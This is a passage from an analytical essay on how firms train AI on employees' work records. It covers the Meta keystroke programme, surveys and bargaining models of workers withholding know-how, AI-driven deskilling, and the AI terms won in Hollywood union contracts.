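Undoing this gets harder at each stage. The firm could delete a stored model answer or let her take a copy with the customer's details removed. Once training has spread her correction across a model's internal settings, nobody can reliably pick out her contribution. Ekelhart and colleagues therefore want firms to record each person's contribution when the system stores it. They also accept that the firm has a fair claim, since it paid for the work and the records contain clients' secrets and other people's ideas.

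Cullen, Li and Li (2025) note in *Labor as Capital* that American law generally gives employees no explicit rights over data about their work, and that whatever they produce as part of the job belongs to the firm. They cite an OECD survey in which about 90 per cent of American firms monitored their workers in some way and 75 per cent collected data from that monitoring. Nine in ten of the firms that collected data did not let workers opt out.

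Meta took a more direct approach. In April 2026 it told employees that it was recording their keystrokes and mouse movements to teach AI models how people use computers, including how they choose from dropdown menus. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), staff could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition to end the programme. Some feared that the data would help to build their replacements. In June Meta let people pause the recording for up to 30 minutes. It suspended the programme after an engineer found that the data, including private conversations, were accessible across the company, so the leak may have done more than the petition to stop the recording. In September the programme was still suspended, and Meta said it would be optional if it returned. Knowing how to use menus does not make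 an engineer hard to replace, but the same method could record more valuable habits.

### What people do when they find out

Cullen and colleagues surveyed 1,039 full-time American workers in early 2025. In areas such as dealing with clients and managing projects, more than 80 per cent said they knew things that their employer had not written down and would lose if they left. Some participants watched a two-minute video about what AI can do at work, while the others watched a similar video which added that AI learns these skills from records of people doing their jobs.

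The second group scored 35 per cent higher on an index of unwillingness to share, for example by documenting their work or handing over their AI prompts. They also seemed more likely to slow down or avoid monitored systems, though that difference could be due to chance.

These answers describe intentions. To run a test with money at stake, the researchers used a job that all the participants did, answering surveys for pay. A later version of the study, with 971 participants, offered a $10 bonus for sharing past survey data. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* reports that 41 per cent of those who had learned that AI could train on such data refused, compared with 25 per cent of the others. The size of the effect evidently depends a lot on what researchers ask for, since the video reduced agreement by only about 3 per cent when the first survey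 asked people for permission to train AI on that day's answers.

In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 61 professionals a realistic task from their own field, such as handling an employee's private complaint about a manager. This captures professional judgement better than survey answers do. Software then turned each person's decisions and reasoning into reusable instructions. Most participants in both groups agreed to share them, including 30 of 31 when the instructions were for human professionals and 23 of 30 when they were for AI systems. With so few participants, the true gap could be far smaller or larger.

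Employees may also have less choice than these participants did. If a firm organizes its work around an AI assistant, someone who wants to keep her methods to herself may have to stop using it, and her output would suffer.

### Why holding back can make sense

In Cullen and colleagues' two-period model, people's work leaves records in the first period. In the second, the firm can fill an empty post with AI trained on those records, either on its own or operated by an unskilled person. The AI's output in that post is the employer's fallback, V. The model sets workers' outside option at zero.

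Suppose Ana and Ben each produce 100 a year and receive half of the surplus. Without AI, V is zero and each earns 50. AI trained on one person's records would produce 50, and AI trained on both sets would produce 60, because Ana and Ben know many of the same things. If the firm owns the records, V is 60, and in the second year each earns half of the remaining 40, or 20.

Ana could keep her best methods out of the recorded channels. The firm doesn't know what she is leaving out, so it can't tie her first-year pay to it. If she holds back and Ben does not, the AI still produces 50, and her second-year pay rises only from 20 to 25. If Ben is already holding back and she does too, the firm has no useful AI, and her second-year pay rises from 25 to 50. Each of them therefore gains more from holding back when the other does too.

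When workers hide what they know, output falls in the first year and the AI is worse in the second. Cullen and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where workers lose nothing by hiding knowledge and the AI is never better than they are, everyone hides everything, and the firm and all its workers end up worse off than they would be without the AI. A firm could in principle gain by promising never to train on its workers' data, if they believed the promise.

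### Selling records separately or together

Now suppose that each worker owns her records, and the firm can use them only by reaching a deal with her. Workers have no reason to hide anything, because better records are worth more. But if talks with Ana fail, the firm still has Ben's records, and the AI still produces 50. She gets half of the other 50, or 25. Owning her records earns her only 5, which is half of the 10 that they add to what the AI can produce with Ben's records alone.

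The table gives each worker's second-year pay under different rules. In the last column the AI is better than either of them.

| Who controls the records | AI produces 50 from one set of records, 60 from both | AI produces 90 from one set, 110 from both |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may use them for AI | 50 | 50 |
| The firm | 20 | 0 |
| Each worker separately | 25 | 15 |
| Both workers together | 50 | 55 |

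In the last column, losing Ana and her records would cut output in her post from 110 to 90. It would also cut output in Ben's post from 110 to 100, because he would do the work himself. Ana gets half of the combined loss of 30, or 15.

Individual ownership disappoints both Ana and Ben because each one's records weaken the other's bargaining position, and neither counts that harm when agreeing to sell. The firm would pay a little more in the first year for each set of records, since having Ana's lowers what it later has to pay Ben. With at least three identical workers whose records are interchangeable, this extra pay disappears. Cullen and colleagues prove that all of them are then worse off than without AI, however strong each is in her own negotiation.

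If Ana and Ben bargain as a union that controls both sets of records, a breakdown in talks leaves the firm with no workers and no records. They get half of everything, including the gains when the AI outperforms them.

Yet individual ownership was the most popular policy in the survey. Roughly two thirds of respondents liked it, compared with a little under half for collective ownership. People may not have thought about their colleagues' sales, or they may distrust their colleagues. Distrust is reasonable, because a union would have to divide the money between people whose records differ greatly in value, and the model leaves out disputes over how to do that.

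Two other assumptions matter more for generative AI. One is that the union can withdraw the records when talks fail, which would be very difficult once a model had trained on them. The other is that the AI is useless without the records, but a general-purpose model already contains much of an average professional's knowledge. If it would produce 40 in each post without help from Ana or Ben, even joint ownership would bring them only 30 each instead of 50.

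Some experts also sell their knowledge directly to AI developers. In a paper described by Rutgers, Robert Wolfe and Aayushi Dangol studied the firms that collect this kind of data from highly skilled people. An accountant who takes this work may improve the bargaining fallback of every firm that later uses the model, including firms whose own accountants bargain together.

### When skill fades

Relying on AI can also weaken the know-how a worker takes with her. In *The AI Skill Trap*, Cai (2026) cites research in which access to AI impaired students' learning, slowed software developers in learning new skills, and made doctors who relied on it worse at diagnosis.

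In Cai's model, expertise is the precision of a worker's judgement about a world that keeps changing. It grows with practice and goes out of date:

next period's expertise = 1 / [ρ² / (expertise + what this period's work teaches) + d].

Here ρ, which is below 1, measures how much of today's situation carries over to the next period, and d measures how much new uncertainty arrives. Suppose a worker's expertise is 20, ρ² is 0.96 and d is 0.006. If she does the work herself and learns 4, her expertise rises to 21.7. If she hands it to AI and learns only 1, her expertise falls to 19.3.

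Once a worker has delegated enough to AI, rebuilding the skill would take too much of her career to be worthwhile, so she keeps delegating. Workers who start above a certain skill level find it worthwhile to keep practising. The occupation then splits into two groups, and new graduates are the most likely to end up in the lower-skilled one. In a version of the model where everyone starts at the lowest skill level, workers' reliance on AI averages 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. A planner who took account of the effects on everyone would choose 0.39, which would still leave some people permanently dependent on AI.

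The gap between 0.88 and 0.39 exists because people who delegate leave records that mostly repeat what the AI already knew, so it has less to learn from. Heavy delegation would then eventually limit the employer's fallback as well as the worker's skill. Cai expects this to matter most in work such as legal analysis and strategy, where results are slow to appear and hard to judge. It should matter less where software can check the answer, as in much programming.

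Workers in this model don't bargain, so inferring the effect on pay takes a further step. If a worker's unaided skill fades and other employers would offer her less, her wage falls too, even though she does her current job as well as ever with AI. She may not learn that other employers would offer her less until she applies elsewhere. She loses less if those employers supply the same AI and care only about what she produces with it.

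People who keep practising could gain because they would become scarcer. That would widen the gap between junior and senior staff that Azar and colleagues found in starting pay, though for a different reason.

### Weak institutions or new technology

In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Economic Policy Institute, March 2024), Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer argue that slow wage growth had little to do with technology and came from deliberate policy choices that shifted power to employers. They point to the decline of unions and the erosion of the federal minimum wage. They therefore think the best AI policy is to strengthen workers' bargaining position in general. The research institute Data & Society (2026) similarly describes the rush towards an AI-first economy as a set of deliberate economic decisions.

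There is good evidence that employers' power grew before generative AI. *The Long-Term Decline of the U.S. Job Ladder* (Engbom, Baksy and Caratelli, 2026) examines why Americans have fewer chances to move to better jobs. Differences between states are consistent with two causes: growing concentration of employment in fewer firms, and wider use of noncompete agreements, which can stop engineers as well as sandwich makers from joining a rival. In the paper's model, these changes cut real wage growth by 0.68 percentage points a year, about a third of the slowdown since 1980.

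The rest of the history fits skilled workers less well. Few lawyers would have benefited from a higher minimum wage, and university graduates pulled further ahead of other workers during the decades when unions declined. Bivens and Zipperer were explaining the pay of typical workers, and they wrote before most of the evidence on pay and generative AI existed.

Technology also limits what a stronger institution can win. If AI raised V from 10 to 20 in the base case, a union could keep the wage at 75 by raising the worker's share of the surplus from a half to three quarters. But if V reached 35, the surplus would be only 5, and a union that won all of it would bring the worker's wage to only 65. A union in that position would do better to stop V from rising.

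Acemoglu and colleagues think governments could also influence V, because incentives affect the kind of AI that firms build. One of their nine proposed policies is intellectual property protection for workers' expertise. This could give workers the kind of ownership that Cullen and colleagues modelled, but it might have the same weakness if each person held the right separately.

### What Hollywood's unions won

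American screenwriters and actors went on strike in 2023 and won contract terms on AI. They renewed and extended those terms in 2026 without another strike.

| | Screenwriters (Writers Guild of America) | Actors (SAG-AFTRA) |
|---|---|---|
| Won in 2023 | Studios cannot use AI text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, or require writers to use AI | Studios need consent for digital replicas of performers, and must pay for them |
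| Added in 2026 | Written notice if a studio licenses scripts to train commercial AI, and a right to request talks about it | Limits on wholly synthetic performers, and new limits on replicas |
| Main gap | No veto over training and no set payment for it | A vague test for when a synthetic performer is acceptable |

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) summarizes the 2023 terms, including the writers' clause on credit and pay. Under that clause, a studio that gives a writer an AI draft cannot use it as a reason to pay her less. This guards against the kind of rate cut that translators took when they began correcting machine drafts. It also keeps V low in the bargaining formula, because AI does not make the next writer cheaper either.

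However, it protects the price of a script but does not oblige studios to commission as many. In its summary of the new contract, the WGA (2026) attributes part of the strain on its health fund to an industry contraction that has reduced jobs. Refilling that fund was a main aim of the 2026 talks. Most minimum rates rose by only 1.5 per cent in the contract's first year, compared with 5 per cent in 2023.

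The Writers Guild's 2023 contract left open whether studios could train AI on scripts they already owned. The guild could still challenge the practice, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). The 2026 contract gives the guild a right to be told when studios license scripts for AI training and to ask for a discussion that can include payment. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the guild's summary fairly light on AI. The terms run until May 2030, a long time given how quickly the technology changes.

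For actors, the larger threat is synthetic performers. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that producers state in the 2026 deal that they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". The union can take a dispute to an arbitrator, which makes this commitment stronger than it sounds. According to the agreement's summary, quoted in The Executive Brief's *SAG-AFTRA ratifies contract with 91.42% approval*, damages may exceed what a human performer would have earned.

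Suppose a synthetic performer saves a studio $100,000 in pay, and the union detects and wins one such case in three. If damages only equalled the lost pay, the studio would pay about $33,000 on average for breaking the rule, less than it saved. Damages would have to exceed $300,000 to make breaking the rule unprofitable.

Actors approved the deal with more than 90 per cent of the vote, although only about 19 per cent of eligible members voted (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*).

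### Rights to information in Europe

Some European countries give workers' representatives rights by law. Spain's Riders Law of 2021 requires companies to inform them about the rules and parameters behind algorithms that affect working conditions and employment. A works council could therefore learn how a system allocates work or rates staff, and object before managers come to rely on it.

The right covers only information, so representatives would still have to negotiate any change. It may also not apply to the situation that Cullen and colleagues describe, since a firm could train AI on its analysts' reports without using the AI to manage them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* also cites research by Eurofound, an EU agency, which found that several European sectors have agreements on AI but that coverage is uneven.

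### Who has no such protection

Very few knowledge workers have contracts like those in Hollywood. Some American journalists do, through NewsGuild agreements that protect union members' work and require human oversight of AI. But only about 6 per cent of American private-sector employees belong to a union, and most lawyers, analysts and programmers negotiate alone.

Hollywood's model would also be hard to copy. The writers negotiate with an alliance that represents the major studios, so no large studio gains an advantage over the others by ignoring the AI terms. If a union at a single law firm won the same clause, the firm could lose clients to cheaper rivals that had not signed it. The job's output value p would then fall, and the higher wage might not last.

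Many skilled workers manage other people, and American labour law does not protect supervisors who organize. In Cullen and colleagues' survey, 72 per cent of respondents said they managed someone.
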